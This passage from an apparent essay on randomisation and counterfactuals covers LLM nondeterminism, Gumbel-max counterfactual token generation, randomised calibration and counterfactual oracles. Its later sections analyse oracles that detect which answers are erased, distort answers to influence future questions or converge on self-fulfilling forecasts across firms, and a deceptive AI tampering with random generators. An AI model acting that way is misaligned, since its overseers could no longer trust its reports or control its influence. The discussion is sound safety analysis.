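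For the estimates in the earlier sections, the owners need even less. Suppose that *N* companies each have a 0.2 chance of receiving a high forecast. Let I_i be 1 if company *i* received one and 0 otherwise, and let Y_i be the profit that it would earn after a high forecast. The weighted estimate of the average profit after a high forecast is

(1/*N*) × Σ I_i × Y_i / 0.2.

This is close to the true average if about a fifth of the I_i equal 1 and the I_i are nearly uncorrelated with the Y_i. Neither condition requires that any I_i could have been different. The Y_i of a company that received a low forecast is still a counterfactual, but it is about investors reading a high forecast, which somebody could have printed.

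The owners could even use the digits of π, none of which could have been different. The first ten after the decimal point are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5. If the owners give a high forecast to each company whose digit is 8 or 9, only the fifth of the first ten companies gets one. The comparison between companies is still sound if the digits are unrelated to how the companies are doing, and it is hard to see how they could be related. (Mathematicians have not proved that the digits are evenly distributed, but they pass the usual statistical tests.) A manager who tosses a coin, and tosses again whenever a favourite company gets a low forecast, is using a process that could easily have gone differently, but her data are worthless for this purpose. The estimate needs the assignment of forecasts to be independent of how the companies are doing, whether or not the assignment could have gone differently.

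Independence can fail even with a good generator. If an analyst tries 20 seeds and keeps the one with the most pleasing results, the draws are no longer independent of the outcomes, although each sequence is as fixed as before. Owners can guard against this by choosing one seed before they see any data. Independence also doesn't help if someone who affects the outcome can foresee the draw.

### Why the same question gets different answers at temperature zero

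Users of commercial language models often get different answers to the same question even at a temperature of zero, although greedy decoding should remove all this randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a large Qwen3 model ran 1,000 times at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and produced 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words about Feynman's birth on 11 May 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

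The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can matter. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which the computer rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A language model adds up a huge number of terms, and small discrepancies can reverse the order of two tokens whose scores are almost equal, after which the texts diverge.

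Thinking Machines found that the order of addition changes between runs mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A common alternative explanation is that the many processing units on a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) concentrates on rounding in this kind of parallel computation, and notes that more digits can reduce the variation but cannot guarantee that it disappears. Thinking Machines concluded that the finishing order is not the main cause, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics chip, gave exactly the same result every time.

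The team rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical, but the new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, and an earlier version took 55. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the adoption of the same approach in another widely used piece of server software. A rival system, LLM-42, keeps the fast calculations, checks the results and redoes the ones that fail. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need identical answers.

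The sceptic can say that this variation is fixed too. The server always computes the same answer from the same model, question and set of other users' requests, so those requests are part of the input. The variation is also poorly suited to estimating counterfactuals. A different answer appears only where two tokens nearly tie, nobody knows its probability in advance, and server load depends on the time of day, which may be related to the outcome. Good news about a company might bring more users to the server and also raise the company's profits.

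Rounding matters above temperature zero as well. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that it slightly changes the probabilities, which can change the tokens the software draws, so a user who keeps the seed may still get different text. Rounding also affects the weights that analysts use to correct for unequal probabilities. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, one program sampled answers from a model and another trained the model on them, but rounding made the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Without a correction, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Weighting the samples by the ratio of the two probabilities prevented this, as did making the two calculations identical to the last bit.

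Fixing the seed also doesn't fix everything else that affects the answer. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an AI agent that handles refund requests. It looks up orders in a live database, and if the database has changed since the first run, the model receives different text and may take a different action with the same seed.

### Replaying one run with the same noise

The resampling experiments did not show what one particular run would have written with a different input. Suppose a language model reads company 20's accounts and writes that the profit will rise. The owners then notice that they left out a note about a large customer who has gone bankrupt. Running the model again with the note would not show whether the note would have changed the original run's answer, because any difference could also come from the new random draws.

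*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) proposes changing the text while keeping the sampler's random draws the same at each position. Reusing the seed does not achieve this when the model is restarted halfway through an answer, because the generator begins again with its first draw, which originally chose the first token and now chooses a much later one. The method therefore stores the generator's state at every token and replays each state at the same position.

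The idea comes from structural causal models, in which every variable is a fixed function of its causes and some independent noise. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst works out what the noise must have been given what happened, changes the variable of interest, and recomputes everything else with the same noise. This goes beyond an experiment, which can show only what tends to happen after a change.

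Let A, B and C stand for "rise", "hold" and "fall". Without the note, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the note, it gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The model wrote A without the note. To find out what it would have written with the note and the same seed, we need to know the function the software uses to turn a random number into a token.

One common method lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a number uniformly from that range, and picks the token it lands on. In the order A, B, C, the run wrote A, so the number was between 0 and 0.5. With the note, A covers 0 to 0.2 and B covers 0.2 to 0.5. The run would therefore have written A with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, B with probability 0.6, and never C.

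If the tokens are instead in the order B, A, C, the number was between 0.3 and 0.8, since the run wrote A. With the note, B covers 0 to 0.3, A covers 0.3 to 0.5, and C covers 0.5 to 1. The run would then have written A with probability 0.4, C with probability 0.6, and never B. The arbitrary order of the tokens in the list therefore determines whether the note would have turned "rise" into "hold" or into "fall".

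Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example of this kind with four categories. One order makes it certain that the third category would have occurred, and another makes the fourth certain. The first answer is also odd, because the change made the third category less likely and left the probability of the observed one as it was. To rule out such answers, they propose a condition called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, a run that wrote A could have written B instead only if the change multiplied the probability of B by more than it multiplied the probability of A.

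They satisfy this condition with a method called the Gumbel-max trick. Each token *i* gets its own noise, g_i = −log(−log u_i), where u_i is an independent draw between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

log p_i + g_i.

This picks each token with exactly its probability p_i. Suppose the noise for A, B and C is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. Without the note, the totals are 0.21, −0.70 and −0.91, so the run writes A. With the note and the same noise, the totals are −0.71, −0.70 and 0.01, so it writes C.

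Averaging over all the noise that would have produced A gives the overall answer. The trick is equivalent to a race in which token *i* finishes at time e_i / p_i, where e_i = −log u_i, and the first to finish wins. For A to win both with and without the note, e_B must be at least 1.5 times e_A (the larger of 0.3/0.5 and 0.3/0.2), and e_C must be at least 2.5 times e_A. This has probability 1/(1 + 1.5 + 2.5) = 0.2. Since A wins without the note half the time, the run would have kept A with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A similar but longer calculation gives about 0.14 for B and 0.46 for C.

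| How the software draws | A | B | C | Share of all runs that change their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, order A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| One draw, order B, A, C | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| New draw, nothing reused | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The middle columns show what a run that wrote A would have written with the note. The last column also covers runs that wrote B or C. Every method in the table gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without the note and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 with it, so no number of samples could tell the methods apart. Each method is a different coupling, a rule for which outputs two distributions give for the same underlying draw. The probabilities alone show only that a run that wrote A would have kept it with probability at most 0.4 and switched to B with probability at most 0.6, and they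 place no limit on the probability of switching to C.

### Is there a reason to prefer Gumbel-max?

Counterfactual stability does not settle this example. The note multiplied A's probability by 0.4, B's by 1 and C's by 2.5, so the condition allows a run that wrote A to switch to either of the others. Both single-draw methods also satisfy the condition here, though a single draw can violate it in general. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that later researchers have found that Gumbel-max is not the only method that always satisfies it.

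Ravfogel and colleagues offer another argument, based on a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed strength plus independent noise from the same distribution, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a language model's choices work this way and it has more than two options, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes the coupling unique. But the proof assumes that each option has its own noise, and a program that draws one number and uses it to pick a token does not work that way. They describe their choice as an appeal to precedent.

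In one sense, software has a right answer. If the company that runs the model draws one number and lays the tokens out in the order A, B, C, then this run, with this draw and the note, would not have written C. Anyone with the code and the stored draw could check it. The answer is a fact about the program, but it depends on the token order, which the programmers could have changed without any user noticing. Chatzi and colleagues build Gumbel-max into the sampler and reuse its actual noise, so their counterfactuals are true of their own software. Ravfogel and colleagues often have only the text, so they infer a range of noise that might have produced it, and the inference is correct only if Gumbel-max produced the text.

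Stability also has a drawback. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this method always raises the probability of the token the model originally wrote. In the example, a run that wrote A has a 0.4 chance of writing it again with the note, twice the 0.2 the model would otherwise give it. That seems reasonable when the token means the same thing both times. But if the question changes from "Should we buy?" to "Should we sell?", the method still favours a repeated "yes", even though "yes" now means the opposite.

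### What the replayed runs showed

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a short story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a magical island. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. When they drew new random noise, the story diverged after a few words. When they reused the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the story then changed and its sad ending became a happy one in which Maeve recovers her lost love. Because the noise was the same, the name change alone caused the different ending.

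They then replaced one random token in each of many answers to 2,000 questions, using this model and a similar one from Mistral. The regenerated text was closer to the original when they replayed the noise than when they used new draws. In a further test with Llama, the single-draw method also kept the text closer to the original than new draws did, but not as close as Gumbel-max did. These results confirm that the method does what the mathematics predicts, but they can't show that one coupling is more correct than another, because stability was designed to keep the text similar to the original.

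The same team also asked models to invent census records and then changed a person's sex or race. In Llama's records, men and women had the same median income. Yet most of the invented men would have had the same income or a lower one if they had been women, and most of the women the same or a higher one if they had been men. These counterfactuals can reveal bias that a comparison of the two groups misses. Part of the finding depends on the coupling, though. Over many repetitions, the average change in income would be the same for any sampler, because it depends only on the model's probabilities, but the share of people whose income would not have changed would differ, as the last column of the table illustrates.

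Ravfogel and colleagues used replayed noise to look for side effects of editing a model. One edit made GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, place the Louvre in Rome. They had the unedited model continue 500 openings from Wikipedia sentences with no particular connection to the Louvre, then worked out what the edited model would have written with the same noise. The text changed by 10 to 15 per cent, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one version into the other. Of 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 per cent placed it in Rome in the edited model's version, and the rest still placed it in Paris. The edited model's versions often changed other details too, such as the museum's founding date.

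An edit that didn't affect the probabilities would leave every text unchanged under this method, so the 10 to 15 per cent does show side effects. Its size is harder to interpret, because the same shift in probabilities can change 30 or 60 per cent of the answers in the table, depending on the sampler. At least 30 per cent must change with any sampler, and any change beyond that is due to the coupling.

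*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the method to produce a version of a piece of student writing that would earn a different mark. It recovers the noise behind the original text, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise. The choice of coupling matters less here because the new version only has to be similar to the original and deserve the new mark, whether or not the student would have written it.

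Oberst and Sontag built their model for medicine, where there is no code to inspect. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and had a computer learn a treatment policy from records that left out blood sugar and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the doctors' policy, though it was worse. Replaying the noise gave the same over-optimistic average because it relied on the same faulty model of the patients. It was still useful because it let the researchers compare each patient's recorded treatment with what might have happened to the same patient under the new policy. About 10 per cent of the patients died under the doctors' policy but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new one. Looking at one of these cases, the researchers saw that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's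 blood sugar was dangerously low, so the counterfactuals led them to the mistake despite being false.

The forecaster's owners are in a similar position when their question goes beyond the program. If they store the generator's state, they can find out what this run would have written about company 20 with the note, given their sampler. But they can't learn what investors would then have done this year, because that depends on the investors' own luck, which nobody has recorded.

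## When can the random cases stand in for the ordinary ones?

The owners of the profit forecaster want to apply what they learn from randomly selected cases to all the others. A draw unrelated to the companies largely justifies this, but the inference can still fail. Somebody may foresee the draw. The random event may be so rare that, when it seems to have happened, a fault or a trick is the more likely explanation. Or the random device may hide one forecast while everybody reads a similar one from another source.

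### Rain whenever the forecast makes it unlikely

Suppose a weather service announces a probability of rain every evening, and it rains the next day exactly when the announced probability is below one half. An announcement of 30 per cent brings rain, and one of 70 per cent prevents it. The Covid-19 example had the same structure, because the outbreak happened only if the forecast was too low to make the government act.

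One day's weather can't show that a forecast of 30 per cent was wrong, so statisticians judge forecasts over a long series of days. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she announced 30 per cent, and likewise for every other number. The calibration score is the average difference between the announced number and the share of rainy days, weighted by how often she announced each number. In the imaginary place, it rains on every day with an announcement below one half and on no other day, so every number she announces is at least 50 percentage points from the share of rainy days.

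A cleverer forecasting method doesn't help if it is deterministic, because an opponent who knows the method can compute its next forecast from the past and choose the opposite weather. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid showed that a forecaster who updates her beliefs by the laws of probability must be certain that she will be calibrated. He doubted that any such forecaster would be calibrated whatever the weather did, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none would be, using a different rule for the weather. After a forecast of *x* up to one half, the chance of rain is *x* + ½, and after a higher forecast it is 1 − *x*. A forecast of 30 per cent therefore brings rain 80 per cent of the time, a forecast of 70 per cent brings it 30 per cent of the time, and no forecast matches the chance of rain that follows it. The simpler below-one-half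 rule appears in Dawid's comments on Oakes. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

Randomising changes the result. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes a game in which an opponent, Nature, chooses the weather. It proves that the forecaster can bring the announced probabilities and the actual frequencies as close together as she likes by drawing her announcements at random. Nature may know her method and the odds of each announcement, but must choose the weather without knowing the outcome of the draw.

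### How a random forecast stays calibrated

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple method. Suppose the service announces only multiples of 10 per cent. For each forecast value, it tracks a gap, the actual count of rainy days minus the count the forecasts implied. Say it announced 40 per cent on 100 days, of which 46 were rainy, and 50 per cent on another 100, of which 48 were rainy. The gaps are +6 and −2. The service then picks one of these two neighbouring values at random, with probabilities that balance the gaps. It announces 40 per cent with probability ¼ and 50 per cent with probability ¾, because ¼ × 6 = ¾ × 2.

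The aim is to stop the sum of the squared gaps from growing quickly. If the service announced 40 per cent without randomizing and it rained, the gap of 6 would become 6.6, and the sum would rise by about 7.6. With the random choice, the sum rises by about 0.6 on average if it rains and about 0.5 if it doesn't. Rain widens one gap and narrows the other, and the odds make the two effects nearly cancel, so Nature gains almost nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other.

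A small error remains, and its size depends on the distance between neighbouring numbers. With steps of 10 points, a refined version of the method guarantees a long-run average error of at most 5 points. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that Nature can always force some error on a forecaster who keeps to a fixed grid. Nature makes it rain exactly when the chance of an announcement above one half is at most one half. The error then reaches at least a quarter of a step, here 2.5 points, again and again. A forecaster who wants the error to vanish has to use finer and finer steps.

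The method uses no information about tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it only repairs the record of past forecasts. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys such methods, which derive each prediction by correcting past mistakes and work no matter what happens. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) notes that, as a result, a meteorologist who knows nothing can imitate one who knows the true process. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a predictor understands anything.

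### Forecasts that leak

All of this depends on the order of events. Random play works in rock-paper-scissors only if the other player chooses before seeing your hand. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) state in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that calibration is impossible if Nature sees the forecaster's draw. Vovk and Shafer describe randomising as a way to hide the forecast until the outcome is settled.

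Investors read a published forecast and react to the number that the owners drew, so they are like an opponent who sees the draw. Suppose a government acts whenever the announced risk of an outbreak exceeds one half. Choosing at random between announcing 40 per cent and 60 per cent leaves the forecast as wrong as before, because there will be an outbreak every time the draw gives 40 and none when it gives 60. Randomised calibration applies only when the announcement stays hidden until the outcome is settled, as an erased answer does.

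Foster and Hart show that a deterministic forecaster can cope with leaks if the test of calibration is more lenient. Their "continuous" calibration score pools days with nearly equal forecasts. In the rainy place, a service could alternate between 49.9 and 50 per cent, and it would rain on every other day, matching the pooled forecast of about 50 per cent. They argue that little is lost by using the lenient score, because people who use forecasts behave in nearly the same way at 49.9 and at 50. That is reasonable for a traveller deciding whether to pack an umbrella, but the weather in this place, like the response of the government with its threshold, changes completely between the two forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas relax the test in another way. Their forecaster needs no randomness, because she announces two nearby numbers and the judge uses whichever lies closer to the outcome.

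*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes that one can always efficiently find predictions that influence events and still pass strict tests of validity, but that such predictions are not always desirable. One example is the accurate risk score that left a patient under-treated.

### Random answers to questions about themselves

The rain rule is a version of the liar paradox, and a programmer can write it as code. The program queries a predicting device on whether the program's own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Neither a fixed yes nor a fixed no can be right.

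In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described the reflective oracle, a device that can answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. Unlike the question-answering systems in the earlier sections, it is a mathematical idealisation that no computer program can fully reproduce. Each question consists of a program and a threshold *p*. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with a probability above *p*, and no if the probability is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

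With a threshold of one half, if the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the contrary program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*, because it outputs 1 whenever the answer is no. If *q* were above one half, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer no for certain, which would make *q* zero. If *q* were below one half, the same reasoning would make it one. So *q* must be ½, and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case where the rules allow a random answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that consistent probabilities exist for all such questions at once, using a fixed-point argument related to the one about a line that has to cross the diagonal. They applied the result to game theory, where each player's best move depends on a prediction of the other's. If the players choose their moves by consulting the same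 reflective oracle, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only her own strategy.

The random answer removes the contradiction, but no single answer is a good guide to the program's output. Whenever the oracle answers yes, the program outputs 0. The oracle's answer reflects the odds before its own draw, and anyone who knows the answer should expect the opposite of what it suggests.

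### When the erasure is foreseeable

The owners of a counterfactual oracle need to keep the timing of erasures secret, because only erased answers earn a reward. Suppose they use the toy generator from the last section and erase an answer whenever the generator produces a zero. Starting from seed 7, they erase the eleventh answer and then every sixteenth one after it. An oracle that has found this pattern could score perfectly on the erased answers and answer arbitrarily the rest of the time.

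A capable system could identify the erased cases without knowing the generator's formula if they differed from the others in some other way. For example, the owners might ask their test questions on quiet days or phrase them differently. Christiano's method avoids this because people pick the cases at random, and only after the system has answered.

The random cases can also mislead if investors can predict them. If investors know that next year's forecast will be erased, they can commission another one in advance, and the erased year no longer shows what happens without a forecast. Similarly, if the owners add noise to a published forecast, investors who can compute the noise will subtract it. For example, when the owners publish 9, the sum of a forecast of 6 and noise of 3, the investors respond to the 6, and the profit is 7.8, as usual. After many such trials, the owners conclude that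 published numbers have no effect, even though each extra unit of an ordinary forecast adds 0.6 to profit.

### Rare events need another explanation

Designers can also put the erasure into a model of the world instead of hiding real answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers a powerful model that predicts how a record supplied by its users would continue. If the record begins with an unusual observation, the model predicts what would probably follow in a world that produced that observation. Users who want a forecast free of the model's own influence could begin the record with the observation that people ignored its output.

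People seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may predict that something is badly wrong in a world where they do, for example that a deceptive AI system has already taken control. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that people first commit to letting a quantum random number generator determine whether they look at the output. The users then start the record with the generator producing the number that means "ignore the output". People could really make this commitment, and a deceptive system can't influence a truly random number.

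But the model's record contains only what people or cameras observed, such as a number on a screen, and a hacked generator can show the same number. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model will therefore assign a higher probability to tampering when "ignore" appears.

Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let *t* be the probability, according to the model, that somebody has tampered with the generator, and let *e* be the rate at which an honest generator says "ignore". Suppose a tampered generator always says it. Then

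P(tampering | "ignore") = *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*) × *e*).

The table uses a tampering probability of 1 in 10,000. The last column gives the number of forecasts the owners would need to collect 100 real erasures.

| Erasure rate | Chance of tampering after "ignore" | Forecasts for 100 erasures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1 million |
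| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 100 million |

Suppose company 20 earns 6 in an honest world without a forecast and nothing in a world where a deceptive system is in charge. If the random cases occur at a rate of 1 in 100, the model's forecast is 5.94, which is nearly the answer the owners want. At 1 in a million, it is 0.06. Both forecasts are correct answers to the question the model received.

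A deceptive system might want people to ignore a predictor because people in the real world will read the model's description of the world that produced the number. Expecting this, the system could make the number appear and then fill that world with text meant for those readers. If it would do so only one time in ten, *t* in the formula effectively falls to a tenth of its value, and at a rate of 1 in 100 the chance of tampering falls to 0.1 per cent.

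Hubinger and colleagues argue that it is dangerous to condition a model on any observation it considers less probable than a hostile superintelligent system already existing. Users may not know the model's estimate of that probability, which could be high by the time such models exist. Asking only about the past, before anyone could have built such a system, would lower it. A related worry has no such remedy. A very lucky number from a random generator would be convenient for whoever runs a simulation, so it may lead the model to suspect that its data come from one. People in the predicted world might also suspect that they are in a simulation and stop behaving normally.

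Real erasures at a reasonably high rate weaken this worry, because the records then contain many ordinary days that began with "ignore". If erasures are very rare, a simpler version of the worry returns. Suppose the owners make 1,000 forecasts a year and erase one in a million, so that a random erasure happens about once in a thousand years. If a forecast goes missing in the first year, they should suspect a fault. A power cut, for example, could have erased the forecast and also affected profits, so the missing case would not be random.

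A low erasure rate also leaves little data for training. If a company's profit has a standard deviation of 3 around its expected value, an average over 100 erased cases has a standard error of 0.3, and an average over 10 has a standard error of nearly 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted their network's progress against erased episodes only, so at a rate of 1 in 100, every 500 episodes on that axis would have taken about 50,000 questions. The owners lose an answer with each erasure, so they would like to erase rarely, but the table shows why they should keep the rate well above the probability of a fault or a trick.

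### A second forecast in place of the hidden one

An oracle can learn what happens when nobody reads a forecast from the cases where its answer is erased, but only if nobody reads another oracle's forecast in those cases. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke ban asking a second oracle. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the two oracles' answers, the owners want the expected profit given that both are erased, E(*F* | E₁, E₂). But the first oracle's best answer is E(*F* | E₁), which includes the effect of whatever the second oracle publishes.

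For company 20, suppose each oracle loses one answer in a hundred. The second oracle has no backup, so it returns 6. If the owners turn to it after the first erasure, people read that 6 in 99 cases out of 100, and the profit is 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is therefore

0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.78.

With a third oracle in reserve, the first would return 8.86. If the owners always kept asking until they got an answer, the best answer would be 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast. The erasures would still happen and the scores would still be accurate, but the device would no longer have any effect.

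Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect owners who really want an answer to reword the question and ask again, or to split it into parts. Answers to different questions are also connected. If the forecast for company 20 is hidden but the forecast for its main supplier is not, investors can work out part of the hidden forecast.

A reader of *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the design, suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will also go unread, which would remove the need to forbid repeated questions. Armstrong replied that every answer would then depend on a very strange world. If each answer has probability ε of being erased, *n* in a row are erased with probability εⁿ, and the person asking would probably be frustrated and behave oddly. He would rather lower ε than allow repeated questions.

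The numbers support his first point. At an erasure rate of 1 in 100, two erasures in a row have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as tampering in the table. Five in a row have a probability of 1 in 10 billion, and anyone who saw that would be nearly certain that the equipment had failed. The lower ε he prefers has a similar drawback, though, because a single erasure at 1 in 10,000 is just as improbable as two at 1 in 100. Using a single draw for all the questions about company 20 works better, because all the answers then disappear together and the probability stays at 1 in 100.

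### Several oracles with separate coins

The owners can enforce a ban on second questions only in their own office. Suppose two rival firms each run a counterfactual oracle and publish forecasts for company 20. Investors respond to the average of the two forecasts, or to the only one if the other is missing. Each firm uses its own random device to erase one answer in a hundred.

When the first firm's answer is erased, the second firm's is nearly always in the newspapers. If the second oracle begins with 6, the first learns to return 7.78. The second, which learns from its own erased cases, sees the effect of the 7.78 and learns to return 8.84. They settle at the value *a* that satisfies

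*a* = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6*a*),

which is 10.39. Neither firm has broken a rule or published anything while its own answer was hidden, and each oracle gives the best answer for its own training cases. But both end up close to the self-fulfilling forecast. A shared draw would have led both oracles to 6, because every erased case would then be free of both forecasts. That requires rivals to cooperate and to give up their forecasts on the same occasions, and one firm that refuses can spoil the arrangement.

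Hudson and Treutlein give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind asking their oracles about semiconductor prices. Whenever one oracle's prediction would not come true, the other improves on it, so together they search for a prediction that would come true. They say that losing any single member hardly affects a group of oracles. Hospitals would have the same problem if doctors who had no score for women in the hold-out set looked up a competing score instead.

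A more radical counterfactual is a world where the oracle doesn't exist. But people in that world who want an answer would build another oracle, and the prediction would include its effects. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that avoiding this requires a world where oracles cannot exist at all. They don't know how to train an oracle to predict that world, because nobody can settle randomly chosen questions in it. The answers would also be less useful, since a world without AI might produce good research on AI safety but would hardly produce good policies for delaying powerful AI.

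They also suggest replacing the oracle, in the imagined world, with a simple one that gives fixed answers. If the replacement returned 6 for company 20, the real oracle would predict 7.8, the profit that follows when people read a 6. The question then has a definite answer, one step away from the no-reader world. The danger is that an oracle able to influence the choice of replacement could influence the prediction.

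### What training on erased cases leaves open

Even if the draws are secret, frequent and shared, training determines only what the oracle does in situations like those it has seen in training. Hudson and Treutlein consider an oracle trained on historical records that its predictions never influenced. Two rules fit those records equally well. The oracle could predict what will happen, including the effect of its prediction, or what would happen without the prediction. Hubinger and colleagues likewise observe that a language model's training data contain no case where its prediction changed the outcome, and none where the prediction should have changed the outcome but didn't.

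Real erasures help with this. As long as some published answers might equally well have been erased, a rule that returns 10.5 for company 20 scores badly in the erased cases, and training pushes it towards 6. The guarantee ends when the questions change. Suppose the owners start adding a line to some questions saying that newspapers will print the answer, and no erased question ever had such a line. An oracle that has learned to return the profit the company would make if nobody read the answer will still return 6. Another oracle with an identical training record may have learned to do so unless the question mentions readers, and it may return 10.5.

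The scores also don't determine how far ahead the oracle looks. A myopic oracle tries only to get the present answer right. One that cares about its total accuracy over time might distort an answer today so that people ask it more questions, or easier ones, tomorrow. Hiding some answers does not remove this motive, because the oracle can still influence people through the answers they read. It could predict the no-reader world correctly whenever that matters for its score and distort its other answers to influence later questions. Hudson and Treutlein think it at least plausible that many training procedures would produce a myopic oracle by default, but they are uncertain, and they knew of no way to test for myopia or guarantee it. One reader of their post commented that oracles would obviously be myopic by default. One reply was that nothing in the training pushes towards myopia.

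It is also unclear which answer the oracle gives when a question has several self-fulfilling ones. Suppose reporting an 80 per cent chance of some event would make the chance 80 per cent, and reporting 30 per cent would make it 30. An oracle that seeks the best expected score would choose 80, where the average squared error is 0.16 instead of 0.21. An oracle that reports its estimate has no reason to prefer either. If no answer in training could affect its outcome, the honest estimate always scored best, so the two oracles behaved identically. Hudson and Treutlein think training would favour honest reporting because it is simpler. An oracle that maximises its score has to compute the estimate anyway and then do extra work to decide what to report.

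These arguments concern what training could produce, and their post reports no experiment. Owners can have an automatic system compare the erased answers with the published answers to the same kinds of question. A systematic difference would mean that the oracle can tell the two apart. Finding no difference would rule that out only for the kinds of question compared. It would not show which rule the oracle follows, because every rule described here gives the same answers until the questions change.

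## What does an agent learn from its own random actions?

An agent can learn what its actions lead to by occasionally choosing one at random, just as the forecaster's owners learn from noisy forecasts. In the 1970s, game theorists adopted a version of this idea to judge players' plans for situations that never arise.

### Rare mistakes in games

Suppose a town has one shop, and a rival is deciding whether to open there. If the rival stays out, it earns 1 and the shop earns 5. If the rival opens, the shop can share the market, so that both earn 2, or start a price war, so that both earn nothing. The shop threatens a price war and the rival stays out. Neither could do better by changing only its own plan, so the plans form a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because once the rival had opened, the shop would earn more by sharing the market. The shop can plan a price war without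 losing anything only because the rival stays out.

In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed testing such plans by supposing that every player occasionally makes an unintended move, as if their hand trembled. If the rival opens by mistake one time in a hundred, the shop earns 4.95 on average if it plans a price war and 4.97 if it plans to share. Sharing is better however rare the mistakes are, so the threat fails the test, and a rival who realises this will choose to open.

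But a surprising move may not be a mistake. Suppose Ann and Ben take turns, and each can end the game or continue. If Ann ends it at once, she gets 1 and Ben gets nothing. If she continues and Ben ends it, she gets nothing and he gets 2. If he continues too, Ann can end the game, which gives her 3 and him 1, or continue, which gives her 2 and him 4. On her last turn, Ann does better by ending the game. Ben foresees this and would end it on his turn. Ann foresees that, so she ends it at once.

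Now suppose Ann continues anyway. If her hand slipped, she will almost certainly end the game on her next turn, so Ben should take his 2. But he may instead conclude that she is less calculating than he thought. If *p* is the probability that she would continue again, continuing is worth 1 + 3*p* to him, which is more than 2 if *p* is above one third. A calculating Ann who expects him to reason like this has a reason to continue on purpose, since she could finish with 3 instead of 1. Selten avoided this problem by assuming that each slip is independent of the others, so a surprising move is not evidence about the player.

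### The chicken rule and its relatives

An agent that reasons about its own code has a worse version of the shop's problem, because its beliefs about an action it never takes can be arbitrarily wrong. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent takes five dollars because of a spurious proof that the ten-dollar bill is worth nothing. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski lists four ways to prevent this, each a modification of the one before.

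| Device | When the agent takes an action regardless of its payoff | What this secures |
|---|---|---|
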